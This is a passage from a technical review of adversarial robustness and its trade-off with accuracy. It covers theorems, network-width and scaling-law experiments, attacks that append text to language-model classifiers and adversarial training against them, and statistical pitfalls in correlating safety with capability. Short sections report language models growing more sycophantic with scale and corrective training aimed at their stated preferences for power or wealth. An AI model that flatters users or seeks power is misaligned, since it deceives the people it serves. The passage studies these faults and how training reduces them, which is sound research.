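Two 2026 papers show that robustness need not increase the data required in the worst case: Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Both measure the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, about v/α examples are enough to reduce robust error to α, whatever changes the attacker can make. Ordinary learning needs the same number in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

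This doesn't contradict the results above. In the "No Free Robustness" example, the hidden rule can be any function of the large features, so v is the number of patterns, over four million. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, v is about d, which is more than the roughly √d training examples that robustness requires in the two-cloud case. Ordinary learning needs only one training example there because the distribution is unusually easy. In both cases, robustness requires more data because it rules out a shortcut.

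The guarantees also don't apply to a single adversarially trained model. Both papers cite an earlier theorem about a class with v = 1. A learner that must return a single member of that class can fail, however much data it has. Both new methods instead train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Montasser proves that, for some classes, the number of classifiers must grow exponentially with v.

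### Simple models and weak attackers

A class of models can also be too simple to contain an accurate and robust classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe a problem by Preetum Nakkiran from 2019 on which every linear classifier satisfies, for some positive γ,

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

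As a linear classifier's clean error approaches zero, its robust error must approach 1, although a more complex classifier could do well on both. (They describe the weak-features result as limited to linear classifiers too, but its proof covers all classifiers.)

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the trade-off in deep networks, because such networks can fit even random labels. Prach and Lampert trained robust networks that fit CIFAR-10's training images almost perfectly under attack but still did poorly on test images. Capacity is evidently not the main limit on such networks for a dataset of that size, though larger datasets may need larger networks.

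Morris and colleagues place no restriction on the model and consider a weak attacker, who can change inputs only by a small amount ε. They compare the decision boundary of the most robust classifier with that of the most accurate one. If the class densities are well behaved, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. The two classes are almost equally likely near that boundary, so shifting it slightly loses little clean accuracy.

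The strips don't fit this theorem because their width shrinks with ε, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed distribution. The constant for smooth boundaries also grows with the dimension, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful for images. With a finite training set, the number of examples the proof needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that some loss of accuracy can remain even with unlimited data when the classes are shaped like Gaussian clouds. In this setting, adversarial training separates the classes along a different direction from the most accurate one, so error on clean inputs is strictly higher. How much accuracy is lost depends on the clouds and the attacker, and the loss can be tiny, as in the two-cloud example with plenty of data.

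### Which theorems allow the frontier to move

The table sorts the main results by whether unlimited data and model capacity would allow near-perfect scores on both clean and robust accuracy.

| Result | Near-perfect scores on both? | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features, Tsipras and colleagues | No | Data distribution |
| Alternating strips, Zhang and colleagues | No | Data distribution |
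| Well-separated classes, Yang and colleagues | Yes | None in the distribution |
| Two clouds, Schmidt and colleagues | Yes | Too few examples |
| "No Free Robustness", Prach and Lampert | Yes | Too few examples |
| Noiseless regression, Raghunathan and colleagues | Yes | Too few examples, and the preference for small weights |
| Linear classifiers, Nakkiran | Yes | Too simple a model |

Where the answer is no, the frontier has a limit that applies to every model. Where it is yes, more data or capacity can move the frontier outward, and only these results are compatible with clean and robust accuracy rising together to 100%.

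Clean and robust accuracy can rise together for a while even under a fixed limit. On the weak-features distribution, a series of larger and better-trained models could go from 50% on both scores to 95% on both as they learned to use the strong feature. The two scores would be perfectly correlated across those models. Beyond that point, each extra point of clean accuracy would lower the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. A positive correlation among models that are far from perfect therefore doesn't show which kind of theorem describes the data.

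Results on real images are similarly ambiguous. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust models has narrowed but not closed, and Bunzel finds that it is still substantial on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100. This pattern could come from a frontier that moves with data and better methods, or from a fixed limit that models haven't reached yet. A dataset can also contain both kinds of conflict, in which case more data would reduce the accuracy lost to robustness only up to a point.

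## Experiments that vary size and training together

The theorems don't establish whether real networks face a fixed limit or a frontier that moves with size and data. Researchers can test this by training networks of several sizes, each with several training settings. In the few such experiments, the frontier moves outward as networks grow, and larger networks lose less clean accuracy when they become robust.

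### What a grid of networks can separate

Suppose researchers train networks at every combination of three sizes and six training settings. Comparing networks of the same size shows how much clean accuracy is lost at that size for each point of robust accuracy gained. Comparing networks with the same setting shows the effect of size alone. The grid also tests the assumption, made in the model with one number for scale and one for training, that this loss is the same at every size. Hu and colleagues' blends of base and post-trained weights at several sizes form such a grid for calibration.

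Varying the training settings of one network measures the trade-off only at that network's size. Training several sizes with the same setting gives one point on each size's frontier, which is enough to show that the frontier has moved but not how steep it is. In surveys, size and training vary together. Model size and dataset size correlated at 0.59 among the 36 image models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested. A full grid removes this correlation by training every model size with every setting.

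### Network width and the weight on robustness

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, using three widths and six weights on the robustness term. Layers at width 10 have ten times as many channels as layers at width 1. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

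| TRADES weight | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.26 / 47.81 | 84.44 / 54.45 | 84.90 / 54.18 |
| 9 | 73.78 / 48.01 | 82.77 / 55.34 | 84.13 / 55.29 |
| 12 | 72.29 / 47.87 | 81.59 / 55.61 | 83.59 / 55.98 |
| 15 | 70.98 / 47.15 | 80.69 / 55.49 | 82.81 / 55.96 |
| 18 | 70.13 / 47.02 | 79.97 / 55.43 | 82.21 / 56.43 |
| 21 | 68.95 / 46.26 | 79.25 / 55.31 | 81.74 / 56.07 |

Clean and robust accuracy correlate at +0.92 across all 18 entries, but at −0.87 among the entries at width 10 and −0.70 among those at width 5. So the two scores rise together across the whole grid but trade off within each of the two wider networks.

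At width 1, though, the correlation is +0.83. Robust accuracy there peaks at a weight of 9, and higher weights lower both scores. The networks trained with those higher weights are inside the frontier, so both scores can improve at once. The pooled correlation also depends heavily on the width-1 network. Across the other 12 entries, the correlation is −0.39.

Wider networks lose less clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy they gain. When the weight rose from 6 to 9, they lost about 12 points of clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy at width 1, 1.9 at width 5 and 0.7 at width 10. The first figure is very uncertain because robust accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Over the full range of weights, clean accuracy fell by 7.3, 5.2 and 3.2 points at widths 1, 5 and 10, respectively.

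The grid also shows that comparing sizes at a single weight can hide the benefit of extra width. The best weight for robust accuracy rises with width, from 9 at width 1 to 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10. With each network at its own best weight, clean accuracy rises from 73.78% to 81.59% and then 82.21%, and robust accuracy rises from 48.01% to 55.61% and then 56.43%. At a weight of 6, however, the network of width 10 is no more robust than the one of width 5.

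Wu and colleagues explain the changing best weight with perturbation stability, their term for the share of inputs on which no permitted alteration changes the network's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. At a weight of 6, it falls from 69.3% to 68.3% to 67.3% as width increases. Wider networks get more images right, but their answers are easier to change, so they need a heavier penalty on inconsistency. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified kind of network, an upper limit on how fast the loss can change with the input grows with the square root of width. In their measurements the actual sensitivity also rose with width, which a rising upper limit alone would not show.

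Trying six weights at width 10 took 192 GPU-hours, so researchers often tune the weight on a small network and reuse it on a large one. These results suggest that this practice leaves the large network less robust than it could be. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100, where raising the weight from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy by 2.5 points at width 10 but lowered it by 0.3 points at width 1.

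### The cost of robustness in larger ImageNet networks

Salman's group trained a second small grid of ImageNet networks, varying both network size and attacker strength. Replacing ordinary training with adversarial training at an attack strength of 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by 17.3 points in ResNet-18, 11.9 in ResNet-50 and 8.6 in Wide ResNet-50-2. At 8/255, the losses were 27.7, 21.3 and 16.2 points.

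The larger networks also gained more robustness. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores zero against the 4/255 attack. If the other two do as well, ResNet-18 lost 0.68 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gained, ResNet-50 lost 0.34 and Wide ResNet-50-2 lost 0.22. These are averages over the whole gain in robust accuracy, so the loss per point would be higher for the last few points.

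Both grids show the same trend, with different datasets and training settings. Each has only three network sizes, and the smallest network accounts for much of the trend. Neither grid is evidence that the loss disappears, since even the largest ImageNet network lost 8.6 points.

### A formula for robustness, size and data

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a much bigger experiment that varied size and data but kept the TRADES weight on robustness at 5. They trained eight wide residual networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. They used between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images instead of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the networks saw nearly all of the synthetic images only once.

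The synthetic images came in seven levels of quality. The measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated images and real ones, with lower values for more realistic images. It ranged from 35.5 for the worst set to 1.65 for the best. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of images and F for FID, the fitted formula for the loss is

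$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third term remains however large both become, and only better images reduce it. Poor images raise the third term and also shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove.

L is the TRADES loss on test images, so it mixes performance on clean and attacked images. To convert it into robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

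$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

For the 316-million-parameter network trained on 100 million of the best images, the three terms are about 0.061, 0.109 and 0.561. They add up to 0.731, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 71%. Going from 6 million to 316 million parameters lowers the first term by 0.097, which raises robust accuracy by about 7 points. Going from 5 million to 100 million images lowers the second term by 0.108, which raises robust accuracy by about 8 points.

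Small networks gain less from extra data than the formula implies. Because its terms are added together, the formula predicts the same benefit from size whatever the amount of data. But small networks trained on large sets of good images did worse than predicted, and Bartoldson's group left most of those runs out of the fit.

With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, the first two terms vanish and the third is 0.48, which gives a robust accuracy of 89.8%, the source of the predicted plateau near 90%. If image quality stays at its current FID of 1.65, the same calculation gives a limit of about 84%. Both figures come from extending the formula and the straight line well beyond any network trained so far, so a better method or architecture could change them. Bartoldson's group estimates that getting close to 90% with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations,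 or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024.

### Whether clean accuracy rises too

The plots behind the formula show only losses and accuracies on attacked images. Bartoldson's group then used the formula to choose good combinations of size and data, and reported both clean and robust accuracy for the resulting networks. One with 79 million parameters reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their best, with 366 million parameters and a larger compute budget, reached 93.68% clean accuracy, only 0.6 points higher, and 73.71% robust accuracy, 2.1 points higher.

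Robustness depended on more than size. The 79-million-parameter network was 0.9 points more robust than an earlier 267-million-parameter network trained with the same compute budget but on fewer images. The two had almost the same clean accuracy (93.11% and 93.25%).

RobustBench lists two more series, from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. In each, one team trained models of several sizes on CIFAR-10 with the same number of synthetic images. The table again gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

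| Network | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53 / 56.66 | 87.35 / 58.50 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 87.33 / 60.73 | 87.50 / 63.38 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 88.54 / 64.20 | 88.74 / 66.10 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise with size in both columns. In the second column, clean accuracy rises by only 1.4 points while robust accuracy rises by 7.6, so boundary error falls from 28.9 points to 22.6. The larger networks therefore resist attack better, which wasn't clear from the ImageNet networks trained at 4/255, where boundary error rose slightly with size.

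In all these series the recipe stays roughly the same as the network grows, so they show the frontier moving outward but don't show its slope. The grid of widths also suggests that a fixed weight may suit small networks better than large ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true with millions of synthetic images. If it is, large networks with a better-chosen weight would be more robust than the formula predicts.

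### Why people also reach only about 90%

One possible reason for the 90% limit is that some altered images no longer show what their labels say. Bartoldson's group checked this with the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members classified the altered images, and later the originals. Their accuracy was about 64% on the altered images and about 25% higher on the originals.

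If people classified all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the formula's 89.8%. Using the answers of the three people and GPT-4, the researchers classed 727 images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise. Others, 39% of the invalid images, had come to look like a different class, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

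Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Part of the apparent limit on robustness therefore comes from the test, which still counts "horse" as the correct label when the attack has turned the picture into a dog.

This small study used three raters, all from the research team. The attack was designed to fool the network, so people might do worse against alterations aimed at them. The close match between 90.46% and 89.8% could partly be luck, given how far the formula is extrapolated.

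The finding weakens one argument that accuracy and robustness needn't conflict. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are always more than three times as far apart as their theorem requires, but an attacker within the usual limit can still make some images look like another class to a person.

### The best scores so far

In April 2026, Bartoldson's 366-million-parameter network still had the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, at 73.71%. A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a stronger attack designed for it brings that down to 73.10%. Only three of the 99 entries are not beaten on both scores by another:

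| Entry | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson's largest network | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23 | 68.06 |

The last two combine a robust network with a second, more accurate one.

Scores are much lower on harder datasets. The most robust entries Bunzel lists reach 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, and 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy on ImageNet, where the attacker is half as strong. Both entries use MeanSparse, and their robust scores come from AutoAttack, so a tailored attack might lower them too. The newest networks in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024.

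Across all entries, the most robust networks are also more accurate than average. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98 robust networks. The same is true on CIFAR-100 (74.87% against 66.61%) and ImageNet (77.94% against 73.12%).

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has shrunk as well. The original TRADES network on the list has a clean accuracy of 84.92%, about 10 points below an ordinary network of the same architecture. A Wide ResNet-70-16 from 2023 reaches 93.25%, only 2.1 points below the closest ordinary architecture for which Bunzel found a published score. But the newer network was trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, while the ordinary one had none. Raghunathan and colleagues found that extra images improve ordinary networks too, so this comparison understates how much robust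 training still lowers clean accuracy.

### Language models with and without adversarial training

Size alone helps language models less reliably. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion) into text classifiers. An attacker could add text to the input but not change the original text.

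Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the input correctly before the attack. Otherwise, a wrong answer might come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness.

Before any adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When they identified spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When they judged which of two words was longer, larger models were no harder to attack, although accuracy on unattacked inputs rose from about 88% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. In Qwen2.5 models, size also helped on film reviews but not on spam.

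Two studies of other text models found the same irregularity. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models, which score the quality of answers, at three sizes. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 and 8 billion. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) covers search models that match questions to documents. In ordinary versions of these models, robustness to attack followed no clear trend with size. After adversarial training, both search quality and robustness improved smoothly as model size increased.

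Adversarial training made the trend more regular in Howe's experiments too. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. With enough rounds, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round required more. The larger models that started out more robust stayed ahead, but training didn't widen the gap.

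Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved during this training, so there was little sign of a trade-off at any size. One likely reason is that the attacker only adds text. The original message remains intact, so a model can learn to ignore the addition without giving up anything it uses on clean inputs. By contrast, an attack on a photograph can change every pixel. The training also included clean examples throughout.

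### Robustness at a fixed cost in accuracy

Another way to study size and training together is to set a robustness target and a limit on lost accuracy, then measure how much training models of each size need to meet both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) did this in a preregistered analysis of Howe's public data for eight Pythia classifiers of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% on the spam task, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value.

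All 16 runs, two at each size, met the target. The compute they needed grew in proportion to N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The number of training examples fell in proportion to N^−0.42. From the smallest model to the largest, N grows about 340-fold, so the largest needed roughly 33 times as much compute and a twelfth as many examples. Adversarial training compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%.

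The exponent may be too low. To keep compute similar across sizes, Howe's group gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and the attacks used in training strengthened more slowly for small models. This probably inflated the small models' compute. Among the four smallest sizes, which were trained the same way, the estimate is 0.25, but it is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

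Canale then ran a pilot that used the same training recipe on seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The aim was to correct specific faults, such as false answers to questions about common misconceptions, without losing more than two points on MMLU. Larger models needed fewer examples to correct false answers, but much of that advantage came from starting closer to the target. The advantage shrank when the goal was instead to halve each model's error rate.

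The smallest model often couldn't meet the target without losing more accuracy than the limit allowed. It succeeded in only one of six runs on false answers and on stated preferences for things like power or wealth. This resembles the image results, where small networks lose the most accuracy. Canale also cites an earlier finding that training with human feedback lowered general test scores in language models below about 10 billion parameters but raised them at 13 and 52 billion.

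A fault that gets worse as models get larger isn't necessarily harder to remove by training. Before corrective training, the share of answers that agreed with a user's stated opinion rose from 61% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 96% in the largest. Yet in two of three runs, the largest model needed 128 to 256 examples to bring that share down to 55% or less, about as many as the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models needed.

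## What each kind of comparison can and cannot support

Buyers, engineers, forecasters and funders all want to know how safety relates to capability, but they need different comparisons. A buyer is choosing among finished models, an engineer is applying a safety method to one of them, a forecaster is thinking about the next generation, and a funder is deciding which research to support. A correlation that helps one of them can mislead another.

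### Choosing among released models

A buyer choosing between models needs their scores on the kind of inputs the chosen model will face. The buyer doesn't need to know why a model scores well, so it doesn't matter that the models in a survey differ in size, data and training, even though those differences make surveys poor evidence about causes. The buyer also has no reason to adjust safety scores for capability, since correct answers are useful whatever produced them.

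When one model is more accurate on clean inputs and another is more accurate on attacked ones, the choice between them depends on how often inputs will be attacked. On RobustBench, for example, Bartoldson's largest network is 1.5 points less accurate than MixedNUTS on clean inputs and 4 points more accurate on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally serious, Bartoldson's network is the better choice when an attacker alters more than about 27% of inputs. The correlation between the two scores across the rest of the list does not affect this choice.

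Average scores can hide failures, though. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis describes a study in which MIT researchers trained thousands of models on data from one setting and tested them in another. The model with the best average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. Some chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. The researchers searched for groups of cases where the usual ranking of models did not hold, so their figures show how large a hidden failure can be, not how often one affects a typical group of patients. A buyer should still test candidate models on the cases that matter most.

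### Predicting what a method will do to one model

To learn how a method affects the safety properties of one model, an engineer needs an experiment that applies the method while keeping the model's size and architecture fixed. Inferring the answer from a comparison of different models repeats a mistake that sociologists have known about since 1950. That year, Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations between states with correlations between people. States with a larger share of foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.526). Among individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118. About 9.9% of foreign-born people aged ten or over were illiterate, against 3.1% of those born in the country. The correlation between states was probably negative because immigrants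 tended to settle in states where most people could read.

Later writers gave the name "ecological fallacy" to inferring a relationship between individuals from a relationship between groups. A survey of models can lead to the same mistake, with models in place of states and versions of one model in place of people. Across the 18 networks in the grid of widths and TRADES weights, clean and robust accuracy have a correlation of +0.92, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.68 points of robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy. Training the widest network with a weight of 6 instead of 18 raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points. The line predicts that robust accuracy would then rise by about 1.8 points, but it fell by 2.25 points.

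Group correlations also tend to be larger than individual ones. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across nine large regions. Averaging removes the variation among people within an area, and averaging over larger areas removes more of it. Robinson explained this with the identity that biologists use to split a pooled correlation into parts between and within individuals. He solved it for the part between groups. Averaging model scores by developer or by year before correlating them will probably inflate the correlation in the same way.

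Comparing a base model with its post-trained version avoids the fallacy, but an engineer who wants to add one part of the post-training needs an experiment that changes only that part. The experiment should use a model close in size to the engineer's own, since the accuracy lost per point of robustness varies with size. It also needs repeated runs, because the last gains from hardening can be smaller than the difference between two runs with the same settings.

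### Estimating both slopes at once

When there are several models in each of several groups, a single regression can estimate the relationship within groups and the relationship between them. Let x_ij and y_ij be the clean and robust accuracy of model j in size group i, and let x̄_i be the average clean accuracy in that group. The within-between regression, as Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, set it out, is in this notation

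$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_W\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)+\beta_B\,\bar x_i+u_i+e_{ij}$$

The within slope, β_W, is the change in robust accuracy associated with one more point of clean accuracy among models of the same size. The between slope, β_B, is the change in average robust accuracy associated with one more point of average clean accuracy across sizes. The last two terms are the unexplained remainders for the group and for the individual model.

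In the model with one number for scale and one for training, the average clean accuracy at each size is 70 + c, and each network's deviation from it is t. Robust accuracy is 40 + c − t, which is the same as

$$y=-30-1\cdot(x-\bar x)+1\cdot\bar x$$

The regression therefore gives a within slope of −1 and a between slope of +1 for both surveys. The pooled slope, which blends the two, was +0.72 for the survey with a wide range of sizes and −0.6 for the one with a narrow range. Bell and colleagues warn that such a blend has "little substantive meaning" when the within and between slopes differ. They recommend testing for a difference first, because if there is none, a single slope makes better use of the data.

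The economist Yair Mundlak published an equivalent form in 1978, which uses x itself instead of its deviation from the group average:

$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_W\,x_{ij}+\beta_C\,\bar x_i+u_i+e_{ij},\qquad \beta_C=\beta_B-\beta_W$$

Here β_C, which compares networks with equal clean accuracy from different size groups, is 2. Two networks in the earlier table have 76% clean accuracy. The larger one (c = 10) is heavily hardened and has 54% robust accuracy, while the smaller one (c = 2) is lightly hardened and has 38%. Their groups' average clean accuracies are 80% and 72%, so the formula predicts a gap of 2 × 8 = 16 points, which matches the actual gap.

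Both forms assume that the within slope is the same in every group, which can be badly wrong for real networks. In the grid of widths, the slopes are +0.21 at width 1, −0.15 at width 5 and −0.59 at width 10. Fitting one within slope to all three gives +0.01, which looks like no trade-off. Letting the slope vary by group fixes this. Bell and colleagues found in simulations that leaving out this variation also makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

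With only one model per size, neither form can estimate a within slope, because every deviation from a group average is zero.

### Forecasting the next generation

Evidence across model sizes suits forecasting better than a trade-off measured in one network, which can mislead. At the end of the original TRADES sweep, clean accuracy fell by about 2.2 points for each point of robust accuracy gained, and the final network had 81.7% clean and 50.6% robust accuracy. Extending that rate to 73.7% robust accuracy would predict a clean accuracy of about 31%. Bartoldson's largest network reached 73.7% robust accuracy against a stronger attack, with 93.7% clean accuracy. Larger networks trained on far more images had a better trade-off than the small TRADES network.

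Bell and colleagues illustrate this opposite error, sometimes called the atomistic fallacy, with an example from American politics. Richer voters within a state tend to support Republicans, yet richer states tend to elect more Democrats. A pollster who concluded from voters in one state that richer states must be more Republican would have the relationship backwards.

The best basis for a forecast is a series of models of increasing size, trained with the methods developers will use. Each size needs its own tuning, because settings chosen for a small model can make a large one look less robust than it could be. A correlation across released models is a weaker basis, but forecasters can use it without knowing its cause. It predicts the next generation well if that generation differs from the current one in the same ways that the current one differs from the one before.

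That condition can fail quickly. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the safetywashing study, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) note that scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, followed scale less closely among weaker models than among later ones. They thought the same might happen with sycophancy, which got worse with capability in the models they tested. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so their correlations are a poor guide to late-2026 models until someone repeats the measurements.

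### Whether to group the data depends on causes

The regression separates two slopes, but *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) shows that no calculation on the data alone can determine which should guide a decision, because the right decision can be opposite in two cases with identical numbers. In Simpson's example of men and women, a doctor should trust the grouped figures, which favour the treatment, since sex may have influenced who got the treatment and the treatment can't change it. If the same numbers described patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, the doctor should trust the pooled figures, provided nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery. The treatment may work partly by changing blood pressure, and comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out that part of its effect.

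Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, sets two conditions for grouping by a third variable. The action under study must not affect that variable, and grouping by it must remove any association between the action and the outcome that doesn't come from the action's effect, such as one due to a common cause.

When the action is hardening a network against attack, size usually meets both conditions. Hardening doesn't change the number of layers, and size affects robustness and may affect how heavily engineers choose to harden. So comparisons should be between networks of the same size. But adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so a developer with a fixed computing budget may have to choose a smaller network in order to harden it. Size is then a consequence of the decision to harden, and the useful comparison is between hardened and ordinary networks that took the same amount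 of computation to train.

When a developer scales up a model, the training recipe is the third variable. Some developers change their post-training because a model is larger or more capable. Someone forecasting the effect of scale should let the recipe vary, since that change is part of the effect. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher should keep the recipe fixed.

Recipes also differ for reasons unrelated to size. A rich company can train bigger models and hire more safety researchers, so its models may be both larger and safer even if size contributes nothing to safety. To avoid this common cause, comparisons should stay within one developer's models. In one 2026 survey that did this, the correlations between capability and safety averaged near zero. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because a company's newer models usually have newer recipes as well as more scale.

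Grouping models by a variable that both scores influence can cause the opposite problem by creating an association that wasn't there. Suppose a team trains equal numbers of four kinds of model: accurate and robust, accurate only, robust only, and neither, so the two qualities are unrelated. If the team releases every model except those with neither quality, half of the released accurate models are robust, while all of the inaccurate ones are. The correlation among released models is −0.5, even though the team never had to give up one quality for the other. Surveys and leaderboards contain only models that somebody thought worth releasing, so a negative correlation in them may partly reflect this selection.

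Grouping by a score is risky for a related reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the average verbal SAT score rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002 but fell within every band of school grades. Schools had started grading more generously, so the best students in each band moved up to the next, which lowered the average of the band they left and often that of the band they joined. Someone who sorts two generations of models into bands by accuracy could likewise find that robustness fell in every band although it rose overall.

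Pearl also proves that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every group makes that outcome more likely in the whole population, as long as the action doesn't change the groups' relative sizes. So if hardening makes correct answers on clean inputs less likely in networks of every size, hardening all of them lowers average clean accuracy, even if the two scores are strongly positively correlated across the networks.

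An experiment can guard against reversals by using every training setting equally often at every size. In the wide survey of the c-and-t model, the heavily hardened networks (t = −4) average 76% clean and 54% robust accuracy, and the lightly hardened ones (t = 4) average 84% and 46%. These averages pool all sizes, but they correctly show that lighter hardening raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. Across the same nine networks, however, the two scores correlate at +0.72. The balance protects comparisons between settings, which the researcher assigned, but not comparisons between two scores that both depend on size. Plotting each score against the setting is therefore safer than plotting one score against the other.

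### Few models, and many of them related

Released models often come in families that share an architecture and training data, so twenty models may provide much less information than twenty independent ones would. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) show how much this can matter in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, which studies language rather than safety. They used 21 models from five families to test which measures of how similarly a model represents different languages predict its performance in languages other than English after training on English examples.

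Two of the measures looked almost equally good. ILO, which measures how often a word's nearest neighbours inside the model come from other languages, correlated with performance at 0.90. ANC, which measures whether individual neurons respond similarly to a sentence and its translation, correlated at 0.84. With model size held constant, both correlations were 0.84.

Holmström and colleagues next shuffled the performance scores at random among models of the same family, 10,000 times. This preserves differences between families but removes any relationship within them. Only 1.4% of the shuffles gave a correlation as high as the real one for ILO, but 40% did for ANC. So ANC's correlation could come entirely from differences between families, which controlling for size had not revealed. ANC may also work within families but have had too few models to show it, since one family had only one member.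 Leaving out one family, OPT, lowered the correlations to 0.78 and 0.64.

Holmström and colleagues estimate that their effective sample size for comparisons between families is "closer to five" than to 21. A correlation of 0.90 from 21 independent models has a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.96, by the usual approximation. With five models, the interval is about 0.09 to 0.99. The correlations in safety surveys have the same weakness, because most of their data points come from a few developers' models.

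An earlier study, *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025), also reported correlations within models, using saved checkpoints. It examined whether versions of a test that need less compute could replace those in which a model writes out its answer. In one lower-compute version, the model chooses among given answers. In another, the researchers record only the probability it gives to the correct answer. They tested checkpoints of eight small language models throughout training. The table shows how closely scores on the lower-compute versions agreed with scores on the written-answer versions.

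| Test and cheap version | Within a model, averaged over models | All checkpoints pooled | Ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Trivia, multiple choice | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Code, multiple choice | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Reading, probability of correct answer | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The low-compute version of the reading test ranked the models fairly well but was nearly useless for following one model's progress. In mathematics, the pooled correlation was lower than the other two, perhaps because each model's checkpoints lay along a different line. Someone who saw only the pooled column would misjudge both tests. The ranking column is rough, since its p-values fit rankings of about five models better than rankings of eight. The checkpoints also show the effect of continued training, not of applying a safety method.

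A correlation across models also depends on how widely the models vary. Suppose capability and a safety score correlate at 0.8 across all models, and a researcher studies only a band of models with half the usual spread in capability. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation within the band drops to about 0.55. The correlation can therefore be weak among the strongest current models even if it is strong across models of all sizes. Reports should give the range of models and show how the correlation changes when each model family is left out in turn.

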